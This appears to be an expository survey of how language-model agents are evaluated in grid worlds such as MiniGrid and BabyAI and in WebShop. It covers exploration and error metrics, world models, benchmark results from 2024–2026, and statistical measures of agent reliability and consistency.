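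### Measuring how well an agent explores

Exploration means acting to get new information, for example by entering an unsearched room. Exploitation means acting on information the agent already has, for example by carrying the key to a door it has found. One move can do both if the way to the door passes through unseen tiles.

An agent exploring a grid sometimes has to backtrack, for example to leave a dead end. Backtracking is redundant when it serves no purpose, such as when the agent enters the same dead end again. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that even leading models backtracked redundantly in partly visible grids, which is partly why its own experiments use fully visible ones.

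Sandfuchs and colleagues measure exploration by coverage, the share of the grid that the agent has revealed:

coverage = cells revealed / all cells in the grid

Coverage suits a task in which the agent has to map everything. When the task is to find the key, an agent that finds it early and finishes quickly has low coverage.

For tasks with a destination, they compare the agent's route with the shortest route on the full map. Path efficiency expresses this as a ratio:

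path efficiency = length of the shortest route / length of the agent's route

The shortest route in the easiest layout is 26 moves, so an agent that takes 52 has an efficiency of 0.5. But only an agent that already knows the map can plan the shortest route. In the key example, even a perfect explorer picks the wrong room half the time, so its average efficiency must be below 1. A low figure may reflect bad luck as well as bad exploration, so a fair comparison needs many layouts.

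Another measure counts how often the agent repeats itself. Zha, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Rank the Episodes*, noticed that many poor explorers in MiniGrid kept visiting the same states, and scored each episode by

N_distinct / N_total

where N_total is the number of states visited and N_distinct is the number of different ones. An agent that never repeats a state scores 1. If each position counts as a state, an agent that walks five tiles into a dead end and five tiles back has visited 11 states, six of them different, and scores 0.55. The measure doesn't distinguish that necessary return from pointless wandering.

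Zha and colleagues intended the score for training. A common way to encourage exploration is to give the agent a bonus of 1/√k on its k-th visit to a position, so the second visit's bonus is about 0.71 times the first. When the layout changes every episode, almost every state is new, and this bonus may reward the agent for lingering near anything that varies at random. Scoring the whole episode avoids this problem. In Key Corridor with three rows of rooms of size 4, their method was the only one in the comparison that reached the ball within 20 million steps of training.

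### Counting errors from actions alone

None of these measures shows whether a particular move was a mistake. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, propose a way to identify mistakes from the agent's moves, without looking at its reasoning. They count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it, rather than comparing the agent with an ideal route.

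A custom grid gives the agent less to see than MiniGrid does. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and at each cell it learns only what is there and which neighbouring cells it can enter. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so a model can't use general knowledge, such as that keys open doors. When the agent finds a task, it learns the names of the linked tasks but not where they are.

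A task is pending if the agent has found it and met its requirements but hasn't yet gone back to complete it. In the key example, the red door becomes pending when the agent picks up the key. At each step, the method identifies which destinations make sense.

| Situation | Sensible destinations | A bad move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | any unvisited cell next to a visited one | an exploration error |
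| The final goal is pending | the goal | an exploitation error |
| Another task is pending and no unvisited cells remain | any pending task | an exploitation error |
| Another task is pending and unvisited cells remain | either kind | both |

The method then checks each move:

1. A move that completes a pending task or enters an unvisited cell is progress and never an error.
2. A move that brings the agent no closer to any sensible destination is an error.
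3. If there is only one sensible destination, any move towards it is acceptable.
4. If there are several, a move towards one of them is acceptable unless it raises the "stale score".

The stale score is needed because an agent halfway between two unvisited cells could pace back and forth forever, and each move would bring it closer to one of them. The score covers the moves since the agent last made progress:

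S = c + Σ max(m(e) − 2, 0) + Σ max(m(v) − 2, 0)

The first sum covers every passage e between neighbouring cells, and m(e) is the number of times the agent has used it. The second sum does the same for visits to each cell v. The first two uses don't count, since a good explorer may have to walk down a passage and back. The term c counts closed loops and equals the number of different passages used, minus the number of different cells visited, plus 1. Walking once around a square of four cells uses four passages and visits four cells, so c is 1.

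Suppose the agent paces between a middle cell M and its neighbours L and R, all of them already visited.

| Move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | M | L | M | R | M | L | M | R |
| Stale score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The agent can check both sides without penalty. At move 4 it reaches M for the third time, and at move 5 it uses the passage between M and L for the third time. Every move from the fourth onwards raises the score, so each one is an error.

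This approach is fair to agents with different strategies. It would accept either decision about the box, as long as the agent didn't then wander. However, it misses poor choices that still look reasonable, such as leaving the box unopened when a return trip would be very long, so the count is closer to a minimum number of mistakes than a full one. The count also doesn't show why an agent made an error. The agent may have forgotten that it searched the room, or it may have remembered and chosen badly anyway. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries to separate wrong beliefs from wrong actions, but in a grid that the agent can see in full.

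Park and colleagues turn the counts into rates by dividing them by the number of steps that called for exploration or exploitation. That number depends on the agent's own path, and they advise against using the rates alone to rank agents. Across 13 models, exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. Some of this follows from the task's design, because an agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found.

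The method would need changes to work in MiniGrid. An agent there can reveal new tiles by turning in place, so the method would have to count seeing a new tile as progress, and the stale score would have to account for the direction the agent faces. Otherwise, the method would count useful turns as wasted movement.

### Hidden information in the two environments

Both environments hide information from the agent, but they make different demands on it.

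| | WebShop | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | unopened product pages and the store's labels | tiles out of view and the contents of boxes |
| Cost of looking | steps, but no loss of reward | steps, each of which lowers the reward |
| Steps it can undo | all except the purchase | most, by using more steps |
| What it must remember | past queries, and how well each product fitted | a map, its own position and where the objects are |
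| What ends a successful episode | the agent's decision to buy | completion of the mission |

In MiniGrid, the agent can settle any doubt about a tile or a box by going to look. In WebShop, it can check product pages the same way, but it can't check the labels, so it has to buy while still somewhat unsure about them.

A WebShop agent can reach a completely different part of the catalogue with one new query, but a MiniGrid agent has to walk to explore. With a limit of 100 steps, every turn or move lowers the reward by 0.009, so checking a distant room reduces it more than checking a near one. An agent that searches everything before acting may get a perfect score in WebShop and a poor one in MiniGrid.

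A WebShop agent can leave a wrong product with a click or two. MiniGrid has no action for stepping backwards, so an agent that takes a wrong step must turn twice, move forward and turn twice more to return to its original position and direction. The mistake and its correction take six steps and lower the reward by 0.054. An agent cannot undo a step into lava in MiniGrid or a purchase in WebShop.

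Memory errors also affect agents differently in WebShop and MiniGrid. A WebShop product page has a title, so an agent with a transcript can recognise a page it has already visited. In MiniGrid, two bare rooms may look identical, and the agent can tell them apart only by estimating its own position. If it loses track of a single turn, every later entry on its map may be wrong.

A MiniGrid episode ends as soon as the mission is complete, so MiniGrid doesn't test whether an agent can recognize that the mission is complete. A WebShop agent has to decide for itself when it has finished.

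Neither environment tests whether an agent knows when to give up, because success is always possible in BabyAI's levels and with the full WebShop catalogue. The calculation with 12 tiles likewise assumes that the key must be on one of them. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that there is no key. Each tile then starts with about a 6.7% chance of holding one. After a look rules out five tiles, the chance for each of the other seven rises to only 10%, and the chance that there is no key rises to 30%. If the agent then finds nothing on four more tiles, the chance that there is no key reaches 50%, and it may be time to tell the customer or the person who gave the instruction that the task may be impossible.

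## How language models perform in MiniGrid and similar grids

Before a language model can play MiniGrid, the harness usually has to turn the grid's number codes into readable text. How it does this can make the same task easier or harder.

### One view in three forms

Suppose the agent is in a room with a red ball two tiles ahead and a blue key a little further off to the left. A text map of the view, often called an ASCII map, could show the agent as A, facing up the page. It could use R for the ball, K for the key, W for a wall, a dot for bare floor and a question mark for a tile the agent can't see.

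```
? ? ? ? ? ? ?
? ? ? ? ? ? ?
W W W W W W ?
. . K . . W ?
. . . R . W ?
. . . . . W ?
. . . A . W ?
```

The text version of BabyAI lists objects and their positions, such as a wall 4 steps forward, a wall 2 steps right, a red ball 2 steps forward, and a blue key 3 steps forward and 1 step left. An image would show the same tiles as coloured squares and symbols.

The list reduces the spatial reasoning the model has to do because it gives the distance to the ball. A model reading the map has to find the A and the R and count the rows between them. But an agent searching for something needs to know whether a tile is empty or out of sight. The map shows this, while the list doesn't because it leaves out bare floor.

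Map tiles that line up on the page may also be misaligned for a language model, because it reads text in chunks called tokens, and a token may cover several characters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, avoids this with a map in which every tile is exactly one token.

A model that is given the grid as an image does not have to count characters, but it must recognise small symbols. Paglieri and colleagues suggest this is hard because pictures of grids look so different from the captioned photographs many models were trained on.

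In the one direct comparison of maps and descriptions, the model did better with maps. Berseth tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on Agentick's 37 grid tasks, once with maps and once with descriptions. It averaged 0.228 with maps and 0.181 with descriptions, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a purpose-built solver scores 1.

### Turning and moving

MiniGrid's agent turns and steps forward, while in many other grids the agent moves up, down, left or right. Relative movement is harder to follow in text because each time the agent turns, the description of everything in view changes.

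Let f be the number of steps an object is ahead of the agent and r the number of steps it is to the right, with negative numbers for behind and left. The three movements change these as follows:

turn right: (f, r) → (r, −f)

turn left: (f, r) → (−r, f)

move forward: (f, r) → (f − 1, r)

The red ball starts at (2, 0), 2 steps ahead of the agent. If the agent turns right, the ball's coordinates become (0, −2), and the next observation puts it "2 steps left". The key's coordinates change from (3, −1) to (−1, −3), which is behind the agent, so the key disappears from the list. Neither object has moved, but a model that rereads its transcript finds two positions for the ball and has to account for the turns in between to work out that both refer to the same ball.

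On a fixed map with compass directions, the ball stays in the same row and column as the agent moves. The agent can also go left in one action, while MiniGrid requires a turn and then a step. Models seem to act as if they were using the simpler scheme. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote special error messages for agents that try to "go left" or "go backward" in BabyAI, which has no such moves.

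It is hard to say how much relative movement costs a model, because the published tests also differ in view, memory and task.

### BabyAI scores in 2024

BALROG, from November 2024, tested many models in BabyAI under the same conditions. The models received a list of objects but no worked examples, and were prompted only for the next action. In some runs, they also received an image of the current view. Episodes came from five kinds of task, such as going to an object or putting one object next to another, and each episode counted as a success or a failure.

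| Model | Success with text | Success with text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2% | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0% | – |

Adding an image that repeated what the text already described made most models do worse. GPT-4o's drop is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 14 points in the paper's results, although the paper's text says that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with images. Claude's published error margins are consistent with a sample of 50 episodes, which would mean 41 successes with the image and 34 without, only weak evidence that the image helped.

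The agents had particular trouble putting one object next to another. The agent has to carry the first object to a spot facing an empty tile beside the target, so it must reason about three positions at once.

The prompt may have caused some of the failures. It described "pick up" as taking the object "below you", but in MiniGrid the action takes the object on the tile ahead. It also included advice to use "toggle" on an object the model was trying to pick up, which does nothing to a key or a ball. A model that followed these instructions literally would have wasted steps. Kumar and colleagues corrected the description of "pick up" when they reused the tasks.

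Paglieri and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard, but its main figure is average progress across all the games. NetHack, the hardest game, lowers that average, so a model can complete every BabyAI task and still have a low score. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four of BabyAI's five kinds of task, with a limit of 64 steps. Without help, the model nearly reached the maximum in two other text environments but still had room to improve in BabyAI.

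### Nine models in text mazes

An April 2026 study by Sandfuchs and colleagues tested models with a harness that does most of the bookkeeping. The agent moves by compass direction through a grid of 19 by 21 tiles and reveals the 5-by-5 area around it, while the harness keeps the running map described earlier. In the navigation task, the map also shows the goal and its surroundings from the start, so the agent knows where to go but not what lies in between.

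The Easy layout has one barrier, which the agent can pass on either side. The Medium layout has an S-shaped channel with shallow dead ends that look promising from nearby. The Hard layout is a nearly symmetrical maze in which going straight up looks like the shortest way but isn't. The agent has 400 steps in each of the three layouts.

Some of the nine models were trained to reason at length before answering, and others were trained mainly to follow instructions. The table covers six of them, with five example moves in the prompt and 13 attempts at each layout. The number in brackets is the average number of steps in successful attempts.

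| Model | Easy (shortest route 26) | Medium (25) | Hard (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (44) | 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (28) | 100% (46) | 100% (40) |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (28) | 0% | 100% (50) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% (160) | 8% (183) | 54% (123) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% (37) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (91) | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) |

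Sandfuchs and colleagues conclude that reasoning models reach the goal reliably but by longer routes than necessary. This is true of GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, but not of reasoning models in general, since DeepSeek-R1 failed most of the time and GPT-5-mini never got through Medium. Qwen3-235B, which has an optional reasoning mode, reached the goal only once in 39 attempts with examples, and the researchers suspect that their prompt didn't reliably switch that mode on. They also think it plausible that the OpenAI models saw similar tasks in training.

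All 13 attempts used the same maze, so a score of 100% means the model solves that maze consistently. It is weaker evidence of how often the model would solve a new one, because scores can depend heavily on the layout, as GPT-5-mini's results show.

GPT-5's path efficiency was 1 in Easy, 0.57 in Medium and 0.75 in Hard. Some of the extra distance was unavoidable, since even a standard route-planning program that replans whenever it sees a new wall would take detours. Sandfuchs and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5 with such a program, so their results don't show how much of the extra distance came from poor planning.

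Revealing the whole grid was harder than reaching a known goal. Random moves revealed 36% of Hard on average. With examples, GPT-5 revealed all of it, but GPT-OSS-120B revealed 45% and Llama-3.3-70B only 21%. The weaker models tended to go up and right whatever the layout, so they got stuck in corners, which a random agent eventually leaves, and sometimes repeated the same moves for more than 100 steps.

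### When the model sees the whole grid

The February 2026 goal-directedness study gives a less favourable account of what models can do with a partial view, which is partly why its researchers showed their agent the full MiniGrid map.

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of GPT-OSS-120B. It moved by compass direction through grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 tiles, ranging from open rooms to mazes. The researchers measured the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route. This share was lower in larger grids and in grids with more walls, even though the agent could see the whole grid. Planning a long route is therefore a source of difficulty in addition to partial observability.

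The agent had no preferred direction. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated and mirrored the grids and swapped the start with the goal. The weaker models in the partly hidden mazes, by contrast, drifted up and to the right. The difference may come from the models, or an agent may fall back on a habitual direction only when it can't see where to go.

Keys had a stronger effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. It succeeded in 71% of attempts, against 76% in the same grid without a key. The model has presumably learned from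 games and puzzles that keys are worth collecting, and that habit caused mistakes here.

The researchers also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and most of the model's moves were consistent with this map. The model's internal map was therefore less exact than the one in its prompt, which could explain some of its errors.

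### Why the two studies disagree about partial views

The two conclusions about partial views conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on how success is defined. An agent that backtracks redundantly, as the goal-directedness researchers observed, may still reach its goal, and the long routes in Medium may include some of this backtracking.

Whether a run counts as a success can depend on the step limit. Sandfuchs and colleagues allow 400 steps, about 16 times the shortest route. The goal-directedness study allows only 1.5 times the shortest route in its fully visible grids, to cut off agents that go back and forth. Under that limit, an agent in Medium would have 37 steps. GPT-5 averaged 44 there, so many of its successes would become failures.

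A partial view usually requires an agent to remember what it has seen, work out its position, keep track of its heading and search for the goal. The agents in the maze study also didn't have to do any of this, whereas in ordinary BabyAI the agent has to do it all from a list of nearby objects. The maze results therefore don't show whether the successful models could have kept the map themselves.

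### A belief that the agent can consult

Kumar and colleagues tested a similar division of labour in BabyAI itself. They wrote a program, which they call a belief-based world model, that keeps track of what the agent knows and answers its questions. A world model is a representation of how an environment works that an agent can use to predict or plan. Most world models for language-model agents answer questions about the future, such as what would happen if the agent moved forward. This one also answers questions about the present, including what is still unknown.

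The program works through these steps:

1. It calls the agent's starting tile (0, 0) and the direction the agent first faces "start-forward".
2. It updates the agent's heading after each turn and its position after each forward move. If the observation stays the same after a move, the program assumes that something blocked the agent.
3. It converts each phrase such as "1 step forward" into a fixed tile on its own map.
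4. Once the agent has seen two adjoining walls, the program can place the 6-by-6 room on that map.
5. It rules out tiles for an unseen object as the agent sees them, as in the earlier search for a key.

The agent can ask "where is the green key" and learn, for instance, that the key could be on any of 12 tiles, each with a probability of about 8%, and that the nearest of them are two steps ahead. Questions don't count as steps. The program therefore handles the conversions between relative and fixed positions that make turning so awkward in text.

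The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two styles of prompt. They also added a separate program that catches impossible moves, such as walking into a wall, before they use up a step. Using both programs together helped every agent in every environment they tried. In BabyAI, catching impossible moves made little difference to Sonnet, probably because it seldom attempted any. Access to the belief made Sonnet substantially more successful and faster.

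These results probably overstate what an agent could gain in an unfamiliar place, because the program contains facts about BabyAI that the agent couldn't have observed. It includes the size of the room and the fact that the target never appears within two steps of the start. For an agent that starts near the middle of the room, this second fact alone rules out 13 of the 36 tiles before the agent has looked anywhere. Kumar and colleagues deliberately wrote the program by hand to test whether an accurate belief helps at all before anyone tries to learn one.

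A simple record of past observations would also save the agent some work. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the probabilities for unseen objects and kept the record. This version helped in some cases, but the full belief helped more. They ran this comparison only in two other text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so most of the benefit in BabyAI could still come from the record.

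### World models written as code

A language model can also write the world model. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Pinductor, a method for doing this from what the agent has seen, without access to the hidden state. It needs a description of the task, a fixed format for states and observations, and ten recorded episodes.

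1. The language model writes four functions in code: how an episode may start, what each action does, what the agent would see in a given state, and what reward it would get.
2. A separate program draws a set of possible starting states from the first function. Each of these guesses is called a particle. It then moves every particle through the actions of a recorded episode.
3. At each step, it compares what the agent would have seen in each particle's state with what the agent really saw, and gives closer matches more weight.
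4. The language model receives the overall score and a list of the worst mismatches and revises its code. This repeats for several rounds.
5. During play, the particles serve as the belief state, and a planning program uses them to choose each action.

The weight of a particle is proportional to exp(−d/κ), where d is the distance between the predicted and the real view and κ sets how strict the comparison is. Leaving out a tiny correction, the distance in MiniGrid is

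d = −log(m³) + (1 if the direction is wrong) + (1 if the carried object is wrong)

where m is the share of visible tiles that the prediction got right. With κ = 1, the weight is m³, multiplied by about 0.37 for each of the two other errors. The agent in these tests sees 3 by 3 tiles, eight of them besides its own. A particle that gets seven of the eight right has a weight of 0.67, and one that gets four right has a weight of 0.125. Because a near miss still earns something, code with one small mistake scores better than code that is wrong throughout, and the language model can see which parts to repair.

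The team compared Pinductor, which uses the language model Qwen 3.6 Plus, with the same model choosing actions directly. The table gives the share of 30 test episodes that each agent won. The last column shows how the planner performs with a correct, hand-written world model.

| Task | Model acts directly, partial view | Model acts directly, full state shown | Pinductor | Correct world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
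| Empty room | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Goal in a random corner | 23% | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| Wall of lava with one gap | 10% | 0% | 83% | 90% |
| Key and locked door | 0% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Four rooms | 10% | 11% | 80% | 80% |

Showing the model the full state hardly helped, except in the corner task, so hidden information was not the direct agent's main problem in the harder tasks. The locked-door result is especially odd because, in the goal-directedness study, a smaller model with a full map opened the door every time. But that agent moved by compass direction and picked up the key by reaching its tile. In this test, the agent had to turn towards the key, pick it up, face the door and toggle it. The two studies also present the grid differently, but the contrast suggests that a model can understand the puzzle and still fail because of MiniGrid's controls.

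Six and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the language model's prior knowledge. Without any revision, the model's code succeeded in 8% of lava episodes and 5% of four-room episodes, so most of the success in those tasks came from testing the code against recorded experience. Prior knowledge also contributed, since performance fell when the team replaced the meaningful names in the code with uninformative ones. Even then, the model mentioned MiniGrid by name in 48 of 50 runs. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how a model would perform in an environment absent from its training data.

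A world model can be wrong and still be useful. In the lava task, half of the final programs treated lava as something the agent couldn't enter. In the real task, the agent can step into lava, which ends the episode with no reward. The planner avoids lava either way, so a tester who looked only at wins would miss the error. It could matter if the task changed so that something could push the agent into the lava.

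### Prompting, practice and imitation compared

The work on world models raises the question of how far a model can get without one if it has practised. Berseth's Agentick, from May 2026, puts prompted models, models trained on recorded moves and agents trained on rewards through the same test episodes. The score is

(agent's return − random agent's return) / (solver's return − random agent's return)

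where "return" is the total reward and the solver is a program written for the task.

| Agent | Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | trained on 250,000 of the solvers' moves | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 mini | prompted, with reasoning | 0.309 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 2 million practice steps on each task and difficulty | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | prompted, with reasoning | 0.228 |
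| Qwen3.5-4B | prompted, without reasoning | 0.023 |

Before training, asking the small model to reason before acting raised its score tenfold. After training, reasoning made almost no difference (0.447 without it and 0.444 with it), presumably because the model had learned which move suits which map. As in WebShop, a small trained model beat a prompted model from a leading laboratory. But GPT-5 mini did best on tasks that involve inferring a rule from a few examples or adapting to changed conditions, scoring 0.437 compared with 0.350 for the trained Qwen model.

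Agentick also lets people play, but the 31 configurations in the paper include no human players. The scores therefore measure how far agents fall short of purpose-built solvers, which might also outperform people. The commercial models tested are all small, cheap versions because the budget didn't cover the flagship models.

### How quickly these results age

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and results on another set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, show how much that could matter. Berseth describes ARC-AGI-3 as 135 interactive, turn-based grid environments. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the puzzles in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%.

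In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported the same month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, so these scores can't replace MiniGrid results. But they are a reason not to treat a failure by GPT-4o in 2024, or even by GPT-5-mini in an April 2026 study, as a limit on language models in general. Astra's two scores also differ by almost 30 points, so the harness still needs as much attention as the model.

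## Task success and dependability

A rising score means that an agent completes more tasks. Someone deciding whether to let an agent use a credit card unsupervised also needs to know whether it can repeat its successes, how much harm a failure is likely to do, and whether the agent gives any warning before it fails.

### Four parts of dependability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into four parts, including "safety", used narrowly to mean that the agent does limited harm when it fails.

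| Part | Question | How to measure it | What a standard WebShop or MiniGrid score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Run each task several times and compare results, actions and costs | Nothing, if the agent attempts each task once |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed after small changes in wording, tools or surroundings? | Divide success after the change by success before it | Little, though MiniGrid's random layouts vary the map |
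| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Ask for a confidence figure and compare it with what happened | Nothing |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Count broken rules and grade each by severity | Very little |

Papers usually report WebShop results as a task score and a success rate, as *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) does. The task score gives partial credit based only on how many conditions are unmet, so it doesn't measure how serious the failure would be for the customer.

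The reliability study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, which tests assistants on tasks that require web browsing and file handling. Each agent attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

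Newer models broke fewer rules and stated more realistic confidence, but they still often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. The study used one harness per benchmark and only 26 τ-bench tasks, after removing those with faulty answer keys, so its detailed comparisons between models are less certain than the general pattern.

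### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let pᵢ be an agent's chance of success on task i, and M the number of tasks. Then

average success = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

success on all k attempts = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) / M

Researchers write the second quantity as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with Pass@k, for which one success is enough.

Suppose two agents each attempt every task eight times, and both have an average success rate of 90%. One is erratic and has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The other is steady and solves the same 90% of tasks on every attempt, but always fails the remaining 10%.

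| Agent | Average success | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% | almost 100% | 0.64 |
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The last column uses the reliability study's formula, the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent either always or never solves it. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate.

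The two agents are equally good for a single purchase. The erratic agent is better for a customer who can spot a wrong order and retry at no cost, because it nearly always succeeds eventually. For unsupervised monthly orders, the steady agent is much better, because the customer can find out which orders it gets wrong and place those by hand.

Real agents fall between the two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that if some tasks are harder than others, the share of tasks an agent completes k times in a row is higher than its average success rate raised to the power k. Raising a published success rate to the power k therefore gives an estimate that is too low, and repeated runs are needed to measure the error.

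Several recent studies have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran an agent five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and optimisation problems. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes three runs on WebArena's simulated websites. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, twice ran online-shop tasks such as finding the cheapest product and applying a coupon. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite older results for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks. The last column of the table below shows what an erratic agent with the same average would achieve.

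| Source and tasks | Average success | Attempts (k) | All k succeed | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun*, computer use | 87.2% | 5 | 84% | 50% |
| Gupta, online shop | 87.5% | 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Khanal and colleagues, τ-bench retail | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, WebArena | 54.8% | 3 | 43.3% | 16% |
| *ORAgentBench*, easy tasks | 39.6% | 3 | 21.9% | 6% |

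The computer-use agent was almost fully consistent across runs. It solved 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so allowing five attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once only to 88%. GPT-4o on τ-bench was far less consistent. Its success rate fell by more than half when a task counted as solved only if all eight attempts succeeded. Gupta's tasks are the most like WebShop's, but there are only about five of them, so one unlucky run changes the result considerably.

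In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, two agents succeeded in 70% of further attempts at worlds they had solved the first time, and in 6% of further attempts at worlds they hadn't. A single success is therefore good evidence that an agent can do a task, but only fair evidence that it will succeed the next time.

WebShop papers rarely report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. The GiGPO agent seemed to fail the same requests repeatedly, so its results are probably fairly consistent between attempts. An untrained model that runs out of steps on some attempts but not others could be much less consistent, even with the same average success rate.

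An agent with a high enough average success rate will also be consistent. At 99% average success, even the erratic agent gets all eight attempts right on 92% of tasks. The best WebShop rates published so far for a first attempt at a new request are well below 99%. Consistency on short tasks also may not extend to long ones. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each, and some models moved several places in the ranking between medium-length and very long tasks. Their longest tasks take a person two hours or more, while a WebShop purchase takes minutes.

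### How far chance can move a score

Even with one attempt per task, a success rate is an estimate. Its 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. At 70% success, the margin is about 4 percentage points on 500 tasks and 9 on 100. So an agent that scores 70% on 100 requests could plausibly have a true rate of 61% or 79%.

If each agent gets its own sample of tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is √2 times the margin on a single score, because both scores are uncertain. That is about 5.7 points with 500 tasks each and 12.7 with 100. The 3-point lead of Wang and colleagues' method over GiGPO, 78.3% to 75.2%, would be well inside that margin even on the full set of 500 WebShop requests. When five methods are separated by a point or two each, their order is mostly due to chance.

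Testers can compare two agents more precisely by giving both the same requests. Suppose that on 500 shared requests, one agent alone succeeds on 25, the other alone succeeds on 15, and they have the same result on the rest. The first agent leads by 2 points. Because only the 40 disagreements affect the comparison, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, instead of 5.7 with separate sets of requests. The 2-point lead could still be chance, but a 3-point lead with equally few disagreements would be harder to attribute to chance.

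An agent's results also vary between runs on the same tasks. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of building web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.001 apart in the ranking, while each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, with 500 coding tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine full runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

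More runs cannot replace more tasks, though, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how the two combine. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

v / M + q / (N · M)

Here v is the variance between tasks of the true chances pᵢ, and q is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the noise within a task. Extra attempts per task shrink only the second term. In their numerical example, 20 tasks with 20 attempts each give a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

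The same formula applies to a WebShop test with 100 requests and five attempts at each. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each request on any attempt, v is 0 and the margin is 4 points, as if there had been 500 requests. If it always solves 70 of the requests and never the other 30, q is 0 and the margin stays at 9 points however often the tester repeats the runs. If the tester only wants to compare agents on those particular 100 requests, the first term drops out, and repeating the runs can make the result as exact as the tester likes.

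All this assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

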